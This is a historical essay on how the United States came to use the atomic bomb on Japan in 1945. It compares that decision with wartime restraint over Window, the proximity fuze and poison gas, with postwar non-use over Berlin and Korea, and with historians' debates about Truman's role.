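By the time the Interim Committee discussed targets, the air force had been burning Japanese cities for almost three months. Bernstein puts the deaths in the Tokyo raid of 9–10 March at about 80,000, which is lower than some other estimates. On 31 May Oppenheimer told the committee that an atomic bomb might kill 20,000 people. The committee was considering an attack that it expected to kill about a quarter as many people as that one raid had.

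Bernstein argues that the war had worn away the older rule against deliberately killing civilians. Malloy thinks the fire raids almost certainly made it easier for the committee to accept a city as the target, although Los Alamos had designed the bomb for cities before the raids began. Stimson had not accepted the raids. On 1 June he questioned Arnold about an attack on Tokyo that seemed to break a promise of precision bombing, and at Potsdam he talked to Arnold about "the killing of women and children." Because he had failed to stop the air force from burning cities, he was badly placed to argue that a city should be spared the new bomb.

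Some people who knew about the bomb saw it as different in kind from the fire raids. Arthur Compton wrote on 28 May that it raised the question of "mass slaughter, really for the first time in history", and that using it was more serious than introducing poison gas. Less than three weeks later, however, he joined the rest of the Scientific Panel in finding no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

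Truman also came to treat atomic and conventional bombing differently. He stopped the atomic attacks on 10 August but let the conventional raids continue, and Bernstein estimates that these killed more than 15,000 people by the 14th. If the fire raids had made an atomic attack seem routine to Truman, that effect ended once he knew what the bomb had done.

American officials had little reason to fear an atomic attack in return. Ord writes that Japan's atomic programme grew to about 100 researchers and was seriously short of uranium. Japan had also lost most of its navy. There is little evidence that this lack of danger affected the decision, because people rarely record a fear they do not have. The objections raised on 31 May to a demonstration concerned duds, prisoners and the loss of surprise, not a Japanese atomic bomb.

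Officials had taken a similar threat from Germany seriously. Groves recalled that before the Normandy landings they warned General Eisenhower that Germany might spread radioactive material on the ground. A comparable threat from Japan would at least have given them something to discuss before they attacked. They expected other countries to build atomic bombs eventually, and Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that the American monopoly would not last. But that danger was years away, and Franck's group in Chicago gave it much more weight than anyone in Washington did.

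Secrecy limited dissent and let the War Department obtain money without the usual scrutiny. It also determined who took part in discussions. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) told Roosevelt on 9 March that when Wallace called the small policy group together, he also invited Harold Smith, the budget director, because they had money to discuss. Wallace did not invite a diplomat, and Groves recalled that Roosevelt would not tell anyone in the State Department about the project.

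Groves told Freed that the secrecy was mainly meant to achieve complete surprise when the bomb was used. Anyone who shared that aim had a reason to oppose a warning from the start. Most of the workforce could not oppose the bomb because they did not know what they were making. By Groves's count, more than 600,000 people passed through the project, and each was supposed to know only what their job required. Apart from the scientists in Chicago, he remembered only two men who objected, both on religious grounds. One was a Quaker engineer who went on working after someone had "suitably talked to" him. Groves was not a neutral witness, but the secrecy he imposed would have kept the number of objectors low.

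A larger group might not have delayed the attack. The members of the Interim Committee knew about the bomb and recommended using it as soon as possible. Bernstein doubts that different advice from the Scientific Panel would have changed the outcome. He also thinks that if Truman had not used the bomb, many outraged Americans would have demanded to know why. A public debate in the summer of 1945 would probably have involved many more people who wanted their sons home than people who wanted to spare Japanese cities.

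### The same pressures in peacetime

Several of these conditions could exist without a war, though usually in a weaker form.

| Condition | Main effect in 1945 | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| A war with a chosen enemy | Removed the need for new authority | Absent; a president would first have to start a war |
| Delegation to Groves and the air force | Removed a decision before the second attack | Possible for planning; a standing order to attack is hard to imagine |
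| Daily losses | Made waiting costly | Absent |
| A cost of $2 billion | Made an unused bomb hard to defend | Present, but a successful test could answer much of the criticism |
| Firebombing | Made mass civilian deaths familiar | Weaker once the raids had stopped |
| No retaliation in kind | Removed an objection | Present for as long as the monopoly lasted |
| Secrecy | Avoided scrutiny and kept critics out | Possible, but harder to justify to Congress |

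A government at peace could build a very expensive weapon in secret, with no rival able to counter it, and still have no reason to use it. War gave the government a reason to use the bomb and strengthened the other conditions. Congress tolerated Patterson's refusals because he told its members that the project was most important to winning the war.

### A bomb finished after the surrender

The bomb could easily have come later. Ord describes how the American programme stagnated under a badly run committee, whose head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He then alerted Ernest Lawrence, and the two pressed Washington to act. Without Oliphant's visit, the programme might well have lost six months, which would have delayed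 Little Boy until around February 1946.

Sources disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered by then. Bernstein thinks a promise to keep the monarchy, Soviet entry and continued ordinary bombing "very probably could have ended the war" before the November landing, though he calls the evidence "iffy". American Heritage replies that Japanese diplomats were trying to keep the prewar empire and that the army, which held the real power, was reinforcing Kyushu.

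If Japan had still been fighting in February 1946, Truman would almost certainly have used the bomb at once. The invasion would have been under way for three months, and daily losses might have been as bad as those on Okinawa, or worse. Even after Hiroshima, Marshall was considering using atomic bombs to support the landings.

If Japan had surrendered in October, the United States would have had no obvious target for the bomb, even with the 509th trained and ready to drop it. American troops would have been occupying Japan. The Soviet Union was the obvious future rival, but it was still an ally, and Byrnes hoped the bomb would make it "more manageable" in negotiations. Congress would have asked about the $2 billion spent on the bomb, and officials could have replied that the war had ended first. They would probably have tested the bomb and announced it.

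The weapon, the organization and the cost are the same in both versions, but the predictions about the weapon's use are opposite. This suggests that a continuing war was nearly necessary for quick use. The comparison can't show which part of the war mattered most, because the surrender would have removed the enemy, the legal authority, the daily losses and the bombing campaign all at once.

### Why the causes cannot be ranked

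All the causes were present in the summer of 1945, and most of them favored using the bomb. If any one except the war itself had been absent, the others would probably still have led to an attack in August. Bernstein similarly considers the hope of intimidating the Soviet Union a confirming reason but not the main one.

The people involved did not rank their reasons at the time, since hardly anyone discussed whether to use the bomb. Groves ranked them in about 1963. After describing the money, the hearings and the angry mothers, he said that "above all else" was the feeling that it would be criminal to have the means to end the war and not use them. He may have believed this in 1945, but it was also the most creditable reason on his list. Truman gave a harsher reason a few days after Nagasaki, in a letter to a council of churches. He wrote of Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners,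 and concluded that anyone dealing with a beast must treat it as one.

Truman's halt to atomic attacks on 10 August is the nearest thing to an experiment. The war was still going on, the project had cost just as much, and Spaatz still had his orders, but Japan had offered to surrender and Truman had learned how many people the bombs had killed. By the 14th, with no surrender yet, he was talking of bombing Tokyo. The offer therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, although nobody can say whether it would have been enough to stop the attacks if he hadn't known the death toll.

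## 1942 to 1953: new weapons that governments held back

War was nearly necessary for the quick use of the atomic bomb, but not sufficient. Britain and the United States kept other new weapons out of battle for months or years while fighting the same enemies. After 1945, the United States also did not use the atomic bomb during the four years when no other country had one, or during the three years of the Korean War.

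### Window

Window was the British code name for strips of metallized paper that bomber crews dropped in bundles to confuse radar. The strips were about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so they reflected its signal strongly. About 2,000 of them produced the same echo as a heavy bomber.

The British Chiefs of Staff agreed in April 1942 to introduce Window, strips that blinded enemy radar. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (formerly Frederick Lindemann), pointed out that the strips would work against the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. The chiefs then withdrew their permission, because German bombers could copy Window and use it against British night fighters. Germany had the same idea and abandoned it out of the same fear, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

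By October 1942 British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle behind Window, so secrecy was a poor reason to delay using it. The head of Fighter Command still worried about his night fighters. Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wrote after the war that by 1942 he had been certain it was time to use Window. Yet the deputy he sent to a conference that November did not press for it, and the Air Ministry postponed it again.

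Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Bomber Command lost 858 aircraft, while the Germans apparently lost 27 bombers. On 15 July the Chiefs of Staff estimated that using Window from the start of April would have saved 286 British bombers, a quarter of the front-line force. With seven men to a heavy bomber, that is about 2,000 airmen killed or captured. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still feared German raids on British cities, but he gave way when Churchill said he would take responsibility for the decision to use Window himself.

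Crews first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Of the 791 bombers that set out, 12 (about 1.5 percent) did not return. Losses had been running at around 5 percent. Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, calculated that the strips made the force look like 11,000 aircraft. The series of raids killed about 40,000 people in the city.

Nearly sixteen months passed between the first approval of Window and its first use, though not all of the delay was restraint. In April 1943 an Air Ministry conference learned that factories were making too few of the strips, and in the wrong size. The factories would presumably have corrected the size sooner if anyone had been waiting to use them. The chiefs then postponed Window's use again, until after the invasion of Sicily.

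British leaders had all the wartime reasons for speed that Groves later gave for the atomic bomb. They were fighting an enemy, were already running a bombing campaign and knew how many men they were losing. They still delayed using radar-jamming strips because Germany could use them too. German bombers did drop their own strips from October 1943, but with little effect over England.

### The proximity fuze

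A proximity fuze sets off a shell when it passes near its target, so a gunner no longer needs a direct hit or a precisely set timer. The Allied version contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver that detected the signal reflected from an aircraft. In August 1942 the cruiser Cleveland tested the fuze against radio-controlled drones over Chesapeake Bay. The Navy had planned two days of tests, but the gunners destroyed all three drones with four shells on the first day.

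The Navy used the fuze in combat less than five months later, when the cruiser Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft in January 1943. Shells that failed to explode at sea sank out of reach, but on land an enemy might pick one up. Kevin Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that General Arnold and other air force leaders feared the Germans would turn the fuze against Allied aircraft. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, therefore banned its use anywhere the enemy could recover and copy it. Citizendium's *Proximity fuze* reports another fear, that the Germans would learn to jam it.

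The ban depended closely on the risk of capture. In 1944 British gunners used the fuze against V-1 flying bombs from a strip of coast where duds fell into the sea. Artillery on land in Europe first fired it in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, 28 months after the Cleveland trial. Part of that time was spent developing a separate version for howitzers.

The men planning the atomic attack also worried that a bomb might fail to explode and fall into Japanese hands. That was one reason they tested the implosion bomb, but they did not postpone the attack until Japan could no longer make use of a captured bomb.

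### Poison gas

Of the other American weapons in the summer of 1945, poison gas was in the situation most like the atomic bomb's. The United States had used gas in the First World War and made more than 100,000 tons of chemical agents during the Second. In June 1943 Roosevelt publicly promised that the country would not use gas unless its enemies did first. The Army kept stocks overseas so that it could retaliate. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the leaking mustard killed sailors and civilians.

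Marshall considered breaking the promise. On 29 May 1945, in the same conversation in which he proposed a naval base as the first atomic target, he suggested using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance on outlying islands. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers and that the Army need not use it on civilians. Chemical officers studied much larger gas attacks to support the invasion of Kyushu. Truman never authorized a gas attack, and the war ended without an American one.

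Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, Allied leaders could fear that it would answer a gas attack by gassing British cities. Japan had used gas in China but had little means of reaching American or British cities with it, so fear of retaliation is a weak explanation for Allied restraint in the last three months of the war. However, Allied troops and Chinese civilians were still exposed, and gas might have slowed an invading army that had to cross contaminated ground.

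Roosevelt's promise is a better explanation. Advocates of gas had to persuade a president to reverse a public policy, while the plan to use the atomic bomb was already in motion and would proceed unless someone interrupted it. Many people also felt a special horror of gas after the First World War, but few Americans knew enough about atomic bombs to have any feelings about them. The contrast supports the idea that advance commitment mattered in 1945, although nobody can separate the effect of the promise from that of the revulsion that helped produce it.

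### The monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The American arsenal was small at first, though some writers on AI have treated this monopoly as a decisive strategic advantage. Scott Sigmund Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the arsenal than the official figures from the Department of Energy (1993).

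| Year | Official stockpile | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official count is more reliable because the government released it from its own records. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) also uses it. But the nine bombs in the 1946 stockpile were not ready for immediate use. They were stored as separate parts, and a team of about 39 men needed roughly two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, only about thirty B-29s could carry them, all in the 509th at Roswell, New Mexico.

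The Army also handed over its bombs and factories to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the start of 1947 under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A commander who wanted a bomb would then have needed the president to order the commission to release it.

Truman valued this arrangement as a barrier to using the bomb. A CrimeReads extract from Wellerstein's book describes Truman's meeting with the commission, chaired by David Lilienthal, in the spring of 1948. Truman said he had ordered the bomb used once and did not want to do so again, "ever." When Lilienthal told him that the commissioners felt the same way, Truman replied that this was why he believed in a civilian commission.

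### Berlin and NSC-30

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in July Truman sent about sixty B-29s to bases in Britain. The Air Force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs, though newspapers called them atomic bombers. That month James Forrestal, now secretary of defense, asked Truman to give the armed services custody of the weapons. Truman refused, saying the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women and children.

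The policy paper NSC-30 dates from this crisis, but Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, had requested it earlier, in May. He asked the National Security Council for a high-level decision on whether the country intended to use atomic weapons in a war. This would have been an advance commitment, which the military had effectively had in 1945.

The National Security Council's staff declined to recommend deciding in advance whether to use atomic weapons. In *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, dated September 1948, they called the use of these weapons "a decision of highest policy" and thought it imprudent to require or forbid their use before anyone knew what kind of war would come. A later staff study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's published series of documents, records two reasons. A decision in favour of use would gain nothing worth the risk of raising the question, and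 a promise not to use the bomb would be unwise without a system of international control.

Butterworth noted in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* that the armed services still had to prepare fully for prompt use. The paper left the decision itself to the president at the time. Soldiers could therefore plan an atomic attack as thoroughly as Groves had, but unlike the strike order of July 1945, their plans did not also authorize one.

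George Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, wrote that public opinion might force even an unwilling president to use the bomb, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. Groves made much the same argument about 1945. The Berlin crisis did not test this argument because there was no fighting before the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

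Truman had not ruled out using the bomb. Forrestal wrote in his diary on 13 September that Truman prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but said he would if necessary.

### Korea

The Korean War gave Truman an opportunity to use the bomb. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Chinese forces drove back the American and allied armies in November. The United States had 299 bombs by the end of that year, according to the Department of Energy.

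At a press conference on 30 November, a reporter asked Truman whether the steps he might take in Korea included the atomic bomb. He said they included every weapon the country had. Asked whether that meant active consideration, he answered, "There has always been active consideration of its use," and added that he did not want to see it used. He then said that the commander in the field, who was MacArthur, would have charge of the weapons. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that only the president could authorize an atomic attack.

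Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. Truman told him privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but American officials kept the promise out of the joint statement, and Truman agreed only to keep Attlee informed. Britain had given up its formal veto under the Quebec Agreement in January 1948.

In April 1951 Truman let the Air Force take custody of nine complete bombs, the first the military had held since 1946. Within a week he dismissed MacArthur. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarizes Wellerstein's view that the two acts were an unspoken bargain, in which the generals got some weapons and accepted the loss of a popular commander. Truman also had a military reason for the transfer, because American officials were worried about a build-up of Chinese and Soviet forces near Korea.

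Custody of the bombs did not include permission to use them; according to Ross, Truman kept the sole authority to order an attack. At another point in the war, he sent bombs to Guam without their nuclear cores. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Establishes Sole Presidential Authority* calls this an elaborate feint. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, discussed atomic attacks in Korea more readily than Truman had. The fighting ended with an armistice on 27 July 1953, before anyone had ordered an atomic attack. Nearly 34,000 Americans had died in battle, but the public had not forced either president to use the bomb, as George Allen had predicted it would.

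### Why presidents did not use it again

A shortage of bombs is a poor explanation by itself for why the United States did not use them in Korea. It had used both of its finished bombs in August 1945, and by the end of 1952 it had 841. The shortage mattered more combined with the Soviet threat, because planners wanted to save bombs for a war in Europe and saw few targets in Korea worth one.

Fear of a wider war better explains why the United States did not use the atomic bomb in Korea. Japan had no allies in the summer of 1945, but during the Korean War China had a treaty with the Soviet Union, which had an atomic bomb and a large army facing Western Europe. This fear also explains the restraint over Berlin, where an attack would have started a war with the Soviet Union instead of ending one. It applies less well to 1946 and 1947, when nobody was planning an attack and so no deterrent was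 needed.

Truman's revulsion is well documented, and he expressed it in private, where he had little to gain from it. John Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman gathered control of the weapons into the presidency "in something like atonement." But Truman did not renounce the bomb. Four days after halting the attacks in August 1945, he spoke of bombing Tokyo, and he later approved a much larger arsenal and work on the hydrogen bomb. His revulsion also cannot explain why the bomb went unused in the last six months of the Korean War, when Eisenhower was president.

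Presidential control changed what happened if a president did nothing, though it gave him no reason to refuse. After 10 August 1945 the next bomb could not be dropped without his approval, whereas previously it would have been dropped unless he intervened. Lauder connects Wellerstein's account to the political scientist Warner Schilling's argument that Truman and most other presidents made the smallest decisions they could in order to keep their options open. If Schilling was right, the same habit would have led to quick use in the summer of 1945 and to non-use afterwards.

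The importance of allied objections is hardest to judge. Attlee's visit shows that they were strong, and the United States needed British bases for a war against the Soviet Union. But Truman had said before Attlee arrived that he did not want to use the bomb, and no surviving order suggests that Attlee stopped a planned attack. British objections probably made using the bomb even less attractive to Truman.

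### The cases compared

Each delay below runs from the date a weapon was usable, or the date a government approved it, to its first use in the setting named.

| Case | Ready | First use | Delay | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy, against Japan | 1 August 1945 | 6 August 1945 | 5 days | Weather |
| Window | April 1942 | 24 July 1943 | Nearly 16 months | Fear of German copying; later, the Sicily landings |
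| Proximity fuze, at sea | August 1942 | January 1943 | 5 months | None; production and delivery |
| Proximity fuze, on land in Europe | August 1942 | December 1944 | 28 months | Fear that Germany would recover a dud |
| American gas, against Japan | Before the war | Never | Unused for 44 months of war | Promise not to use it first |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949 | 9 bombs in 1946 | Never | Unused | No war; decision left to the president |
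| Atomic bomb, Korea | Before the war | Never | Unused for 37 months of war | Truman's stated wish not to use it |

Window, gas and Korea each show that a government at war does not always use a powerful new weapon as soon as it can. Advance commitments did not always hold either. The promise on gas did, but the British chiefs approved Window in April 1942 and reversed themselves after Cherwell objected. A plan to use a weapon seems to have mattered most when nobody with authority reopened the decision, as in 1945.

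In several of the other cases, the enemy could respond to the new weapon in ways that Japan could not respond to the atomic bomb in August 1945. Germany could copy Window or a captured fuze, and the Soviet Union could answer an attack in Korea with a war in Europe. Gas does not fit this pattern well, because Japan could not have matched an American gas campaign that summer either, yet Truman did not order one.

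These comparisons cannot show how long governments usually wait, because all except Little Boy and the fuze at sea were selected as cases of restraint. Window and the fuze also share one explanation, and Truman was president for most of the postwar cases, so there are fewer independent examples than rows in the table. Window was a defence for bombers, so it is an imperfect guide to how a government would treat a bomb that could destroy a city.

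A fairer sample would include weapons that armies hurried into battle. Britain sent its first tanks into action at the Somme in September 1916, about seven months after a successful trial. Only 49 were ready, and some officers had wanted to wait until there were enough for a much larger attack.

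## 1947 to 2026: historians on who decided, and when

The 509th dropped Little Boy five days after it was ready. The time taken to decide to use the bomb is much harder to measure, because historians disagree about who decided, when, and whether anyone made a decision at all.

### Stimson's article

Critics attacked the bombings on pacifist and religious grounds in August 1945. *The Historiography of Hiroshima* (2025), a pro-Truman survey, dates a different kind of criticism to mid-1946. Conant urged the retired Stimson to reply, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. Harper's Magazine published *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* under Stimson's name in February 1947.

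Stimson had a lot of help with his 1947 article. History News Network reports that Harvey Bundy supplied a memorandum, Bundy's son McGeorge did most of the writing, and Groves and several senior officials edited the draft. Groves had also pushed for such an article. Wellerstein found several drafts that Groves had sent to Harvey Bundy, but he dates them to November 1946 in the text of his post and November 1945 in a footnote. The later year is more likely, since it fits the new criticism of 1946.

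Stimson wrote that he and his colleagues had weighed the alternatives and that the bombing was "our least abhorrent choice." He said the Interim Committee had carefully considered a detailed warning and a demonstration, and that an invasion might have caused over a million American casualties. In his account, Truman made the decision by accepting the policy in Stimson's memorandum of 2 July, which was to warn Japan and attack if it refused to surrender. After Japan refused on 28 July, Stimson wrote, the United States "could only proceed."

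The documents don't fit Stimson's sequence well. He left out the strike order, which he had approved three days before Japan's refusal. His casualty figure was far higher than staff planners' 1945 estimates. He also wrote that the common objective throughout the war was to be the first to build an atomic weapon "and use it." If so, officials had decided to use the bomb years before July 1945, and by then could only have been weighing how and when.

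Time's *National Affairs* concluded from the article that Stimson, more than any other man, was responsible for the decision. Truman claimed the decision for himself. Kuznick quotes a 1948 letter in which Truman told his sister that he had ordered both bombings on the trip home from Potsdam. Truman later gave the same mistaken date to the air force historian James Cate. In his 1955 memoirs, he wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb had been his.

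### Groves on noninterference

Groves helped edit Stimson's account of a careful decision, but he later wrote that Truman's decision was one of noninterference with existing plans. He also wrote that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it put more money and effort into the project. Kuznick quotes Groves saying more bluntly that Truman "did not so much say 'yes' as not say 'no,'" and calling him "a little boy on a toboggan" in Look magazine in 1963.

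By Groves's account, nobody can date the decision, because the commitment grew with the spending from 1942 onwards. Groves was in a good position to know how little Truman had been involved, but he also had a motive for describing events this way, since a passive president made Groves the man who had run everything.

Kuznick objects that observers have cited the project's momentum to play down Truman's responsibility. Stimson had warned Truman in April that atomic bombs might destroy modern civilization, but Truman still declined to clarify the surrender terms or let Stalin sign the Potsdam Declaration. Truman did make these diplomatic choices, but they don't show that he reviewed the plan of attack.

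### The Soviet Union as the audience

Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the Soviet Union was the main audience for the bomb. Wellerstein, following Walker, summarizes the case as four claims. Japan was already beaten, and American intelligence knew it. Japan was ready to surrender without an invasion. The United States used the bomb to gain postwar influence over the Soviet Union. The emperor surrendered mainly because of the Soviet attack and cited the bomb as an acceptable excuse.

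This reading holds only if Truman and Byrnes made a real decision between May and the end of July. Part of the evidence is Davies's diary entry of 21 May about delaying the conference until after the test. Kuznick adds that Byrnes made his anti-Soviet motives clear when he met Szilard and two other scientists on 28 May. Groves later said he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project.

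In a 2016 interview with Cindy Kelly, J. Samuel Walker, a historian who wrote a book on the decision, accepted that Byrnes expected the bomb to impress the Soviets and talked to Truman about it. But Walker thought Truman used the bomb for military reasons, because Truman was listening to his military advisers and Byrnes was not one of them. Walker also did not see how Byrnes thought the bomb would work as a threat in negotiations.

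The point about advisers is weaker than it looks, because at Potsdam Truman sided with Byrnes against Stimson on when to warn Japan and what to promise it. Still, the evidence for a Soviet motive is much stronger for Byrnes than for Truman, and such a motive cannot explain the date of the attack, which Groves had forecast in August 1944.

*The Historiography of Hiroshima* claims that books and articles of the 1990s proved the critics of Truman's decision wrong "beyond a reasonable doubt." This overstates the case against a Soviet motive, which Walker still accepts as a secondary benefit. The verdict is fairer when applied to the critics' claim that Japan was ready to surrender. The peace terms Japanese leaders had in mind would have kept the emperor's full powers, and the army was prepared to lose huge numbers of civilians to get them.

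### An assumption that nobody reopened

Barton Bernstein dated the decision to Roosevelt's presidency. He argued that Truman inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb and saw no reason to question it. The wording of the advisers' papers supports him, but Roosevelt still treated the bomb's use as an open question in September 1944.

Walker's position lies between Stimson's and Alperovitz's. At a 2013 workshop he said that historians were moving towards this middle ground and that the argument had cooled. Kuznick, who was also there, promptly defended Alperovitz's side. Walker told Kelly that for Truman the bomb was an easy and obvious decision, with "no real deliberation." In this account Truman still made the decision, but he had almost nothing to decide because the government was going to use the bomb once it was ready.

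Malloy also finds no deliberation over whether to use the bomb, but he concludes that historians should stop looking for a choice between use and non-use and should instead date the choices that officials did make. He places the most important ones in the four days from 28 to 31 May, when Stimson and his colleagues put off the surrender terms and discussed targets. In his account, Stimson mattered a great deal but did not control the outcome.

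### Wellerstein on what Truman understood

Robert Messer, in *New Evidence on Truman's Decision*, used Truman's private journal and letters to ask what the president knew and when he knew it. Decades later, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025), Alex Wellerstein asked the same question about every stage of the planning. Ross explains that Wellerstein rejects the usual question, why Truman chose to drop the bomb, because it assumes that Truman made a choice and understood it.

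Wellerstein acknowledges that scholars have known for several decades that Truman played a small part in the decision. A review in Bunk quotes Frank, a Truman biographer, who wrote that as a practical matter the decision "had been made for him." Wellerstein's contribution is his account of what Truman believed he was approving.

According to Next Big Idea Club, Truman made one real decision about the bomb before Hiroshima, which was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto. He misunderstood it as a choice between a city and a military base. Ross adds that Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto. Truman therefore thought he had spared civilians. He learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city, and had no warning that the military was about to bomb another. On this account, his 10 August order to stop atomic bombing was his first properly informed major decision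 about the bomb.

In an interview with Will Thomas (2026), *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, Wellerstein described how he reached this view. He had been studying Kyoto when he reread the diary entry in which Truman called the target "purely military." He decided that the entry made more sense as an accurate record of what Truman thought than as an attempt to mislead. He then reviewed each documented contact between Truman and the planners, and stopped assuming there had been others.

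He has evidence besides the diary. According to the review in Publishers Weekly, officials showed Truman a sample announcement that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target when Nagasaki was not on the target list. Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die.

Wellerstein (2018), in *A "purely military" target?*, also compared drafts of Truman's 9 August speech. One draft called Hiroshima purely a military base. By the time he spoke, Truman had seen a photograph of the ruined city. He dropped "purely" and said only that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible." He may have made the change because he had learned that the description was false, but he might also have known the truth all along and changed the wording once newspapers reported that the city was gone.

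### The reviews of 2026

Most reviewers praised Wellerstein's book. His website quotes favourable reviews from the Economist, Foreign Affairs and the Times Literary Supplement, among others, though an author's own selection is likely to be favourable. The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) announced that the book had won the institute's prize for a "bold and arresting interpretation."

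The institute says that Truman played a role in the decision, though not the central one. Wellerstein goes further on his own page for the book, writing that Truman did "not take part in the decision to use the bomb." The institute's version is easier to defend, since Truman knew the attack was coming and could have stopped it.

Two reviewers criticized the book's coverage. Ross found the chapters on 1945 to 1950 thinner than those on the bombing and on Korea, and wanted more on whether later presidents followed Truman's example. Lauder was surprised that the book does not cite Warner Schilling's article on the hydrogen bomb, because Schilling's idea of deciding without actually choosing fits Truman's assent to the target list so well.

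*A Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), a book review in Lawyers, Guns & Money, raises the more basic question of whether anyone decided to drop the bombs. The reviewer felt at one point that nobody had, which terrified him. On reflection he thought this was not quite right, because even with Truman out of the loop, Stimson and Groves were primarily responsible for destroying Hiroshima. The strike order supports his view, though Marshall approved it along with Stimson.

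In *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, Horgan (2026) reports that Wellerstein attributes the bombings to "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and an assumption that nearly everyone shared. Horgan, a colleague at his institute, asked him whether this made individual choice an illusion. Wellerstein said it did not. He thought another president might have used nuclear weapons in Korea, and he disliked any view of history that excused Hitler.

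He has also acknowledged the limits of his method, telling Thomas that the record is imperfect, that some conversations undoubtedly went unrecorded, and that he tries to say where he is making an interpretive leap. He does not expect a final answer. This reasonably answers the charge of overconfidence, but it leaves open how much can be inferred from gaps in the record.

### Testing the argument against the documents

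Some of the documents from before the attack count against Wellerstein. The memorandum that Stimson used to brief Truman on 25 April said that one bomb "could destroy a whole city." Truman therefore knew what the weapon could do, but he might still have expected the military to aim it at a base. Stimson's remark to him on 6 June is harder to reconcile with Wellerstein's view. Stimson said he worried that the air force would leave the new weapon no fair background. Truman said he understood, and the worry made little sense unless the target was a city.

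Byrnes poses another difficulty for Wellerstein's method. He was Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee when it recommended a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as a target, and he sailed to Europe with Truman in July. They had days to talk about the bomb, and there is no reason to expect a record of everything they said. Byrnes may never have mentioned the houses, but Wellerstein's method cannot establish whether he did.

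The July papers support a more favorable view of Truman. Stimson called the bombing of Kyoto a "wanton act" on 24 July, which implied that bombing the other targets would not be. The next day Truman wrote in his diary that the targets would be soldiers and sailors. Kuznick also quotes a 1949 interview in which an angry Admiral Leahy recalled Truman telling him that they would hit only military objectives. If Truman was deceiving anyone, he was also deceiving Leahy, his chief of staff. Leahy was speaking four years later, but his memory agrees with Truman's diary, which had not been published.

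Wellerstein told Thomas that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought that Truman wanted or needed to see the strike order. Malloy thinks they discussed it with Truman. Neither historian has a document that proves his view. The order named four cities and authorized further bombs, so if Truman did read it, Wellerstein's case would be much weaker.

Wellerstein writes that Truman did not know a second bomb would be ready within days, and that nobody warned him of the attack on Nagasaki. Nothing in the surviving papers contradicts this. Ross states the claim more broadly, writing that Truman probably did not understand that the United States would drop additional bombs. That cannot be right as worded, because Truman publicly threatened Japan with more on 6 August.

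Truman's letter to Senator Richard Russell on 9 August is hard to reconcile with any historian's account. He wrote that he regretted the necessity of wiping out whole populations and would not do it until it was "absolutely necessary." By Wellerstein's dating, he had learned the day before that Hiroshima was a city, yet he wrote as if he had not already wiped out a population, perhaps because he had taken in only part of the news.

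Truman probably believed that the first target was mainly military, though he had heard enough that he could have learned otherwise by asking. It is less certain that learning the truth changed what he was willing to do, since he was fully informed by the time he talked of bombing Tokyo on 14 August.

### Did the bomb end the war?

Stimson wrote in 1947 that all the evidence he had seen indicated that the atomic bomb was the controlling factor in Japan's surrender. Yet one of the sources he listed, a report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, had concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bombs or Soviet entry into the war.

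Japan's leaders were divided when they met on 9 August. One side wanted to surrender on the single condition that the emperor kept his throne. The other side, as Walker described it to Kelly, also wanted Japan to avoid occupation of most of the country, disarm its own forces and hold its own war crimes trials. The emperor broke the deadlock that night in favour of the single condition. By then Japan had suffered two atomic bombings and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria within four days.

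Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who worked from Japanese and Soviet sources as well as American ones, gives more weight to the Soviet invasion. Until 9 August, Japan's leaders hoped that Moscow would mediate a better peace. Ward Wilson, in a book on myths about nuclear weapons, makes a similar case from the leaders' recorded reactions. He argues that after Hiroshima they could still hope that their intact army or Soviet mediation would spare them unconditional surrender, but the Soviet attack ended both hopes.

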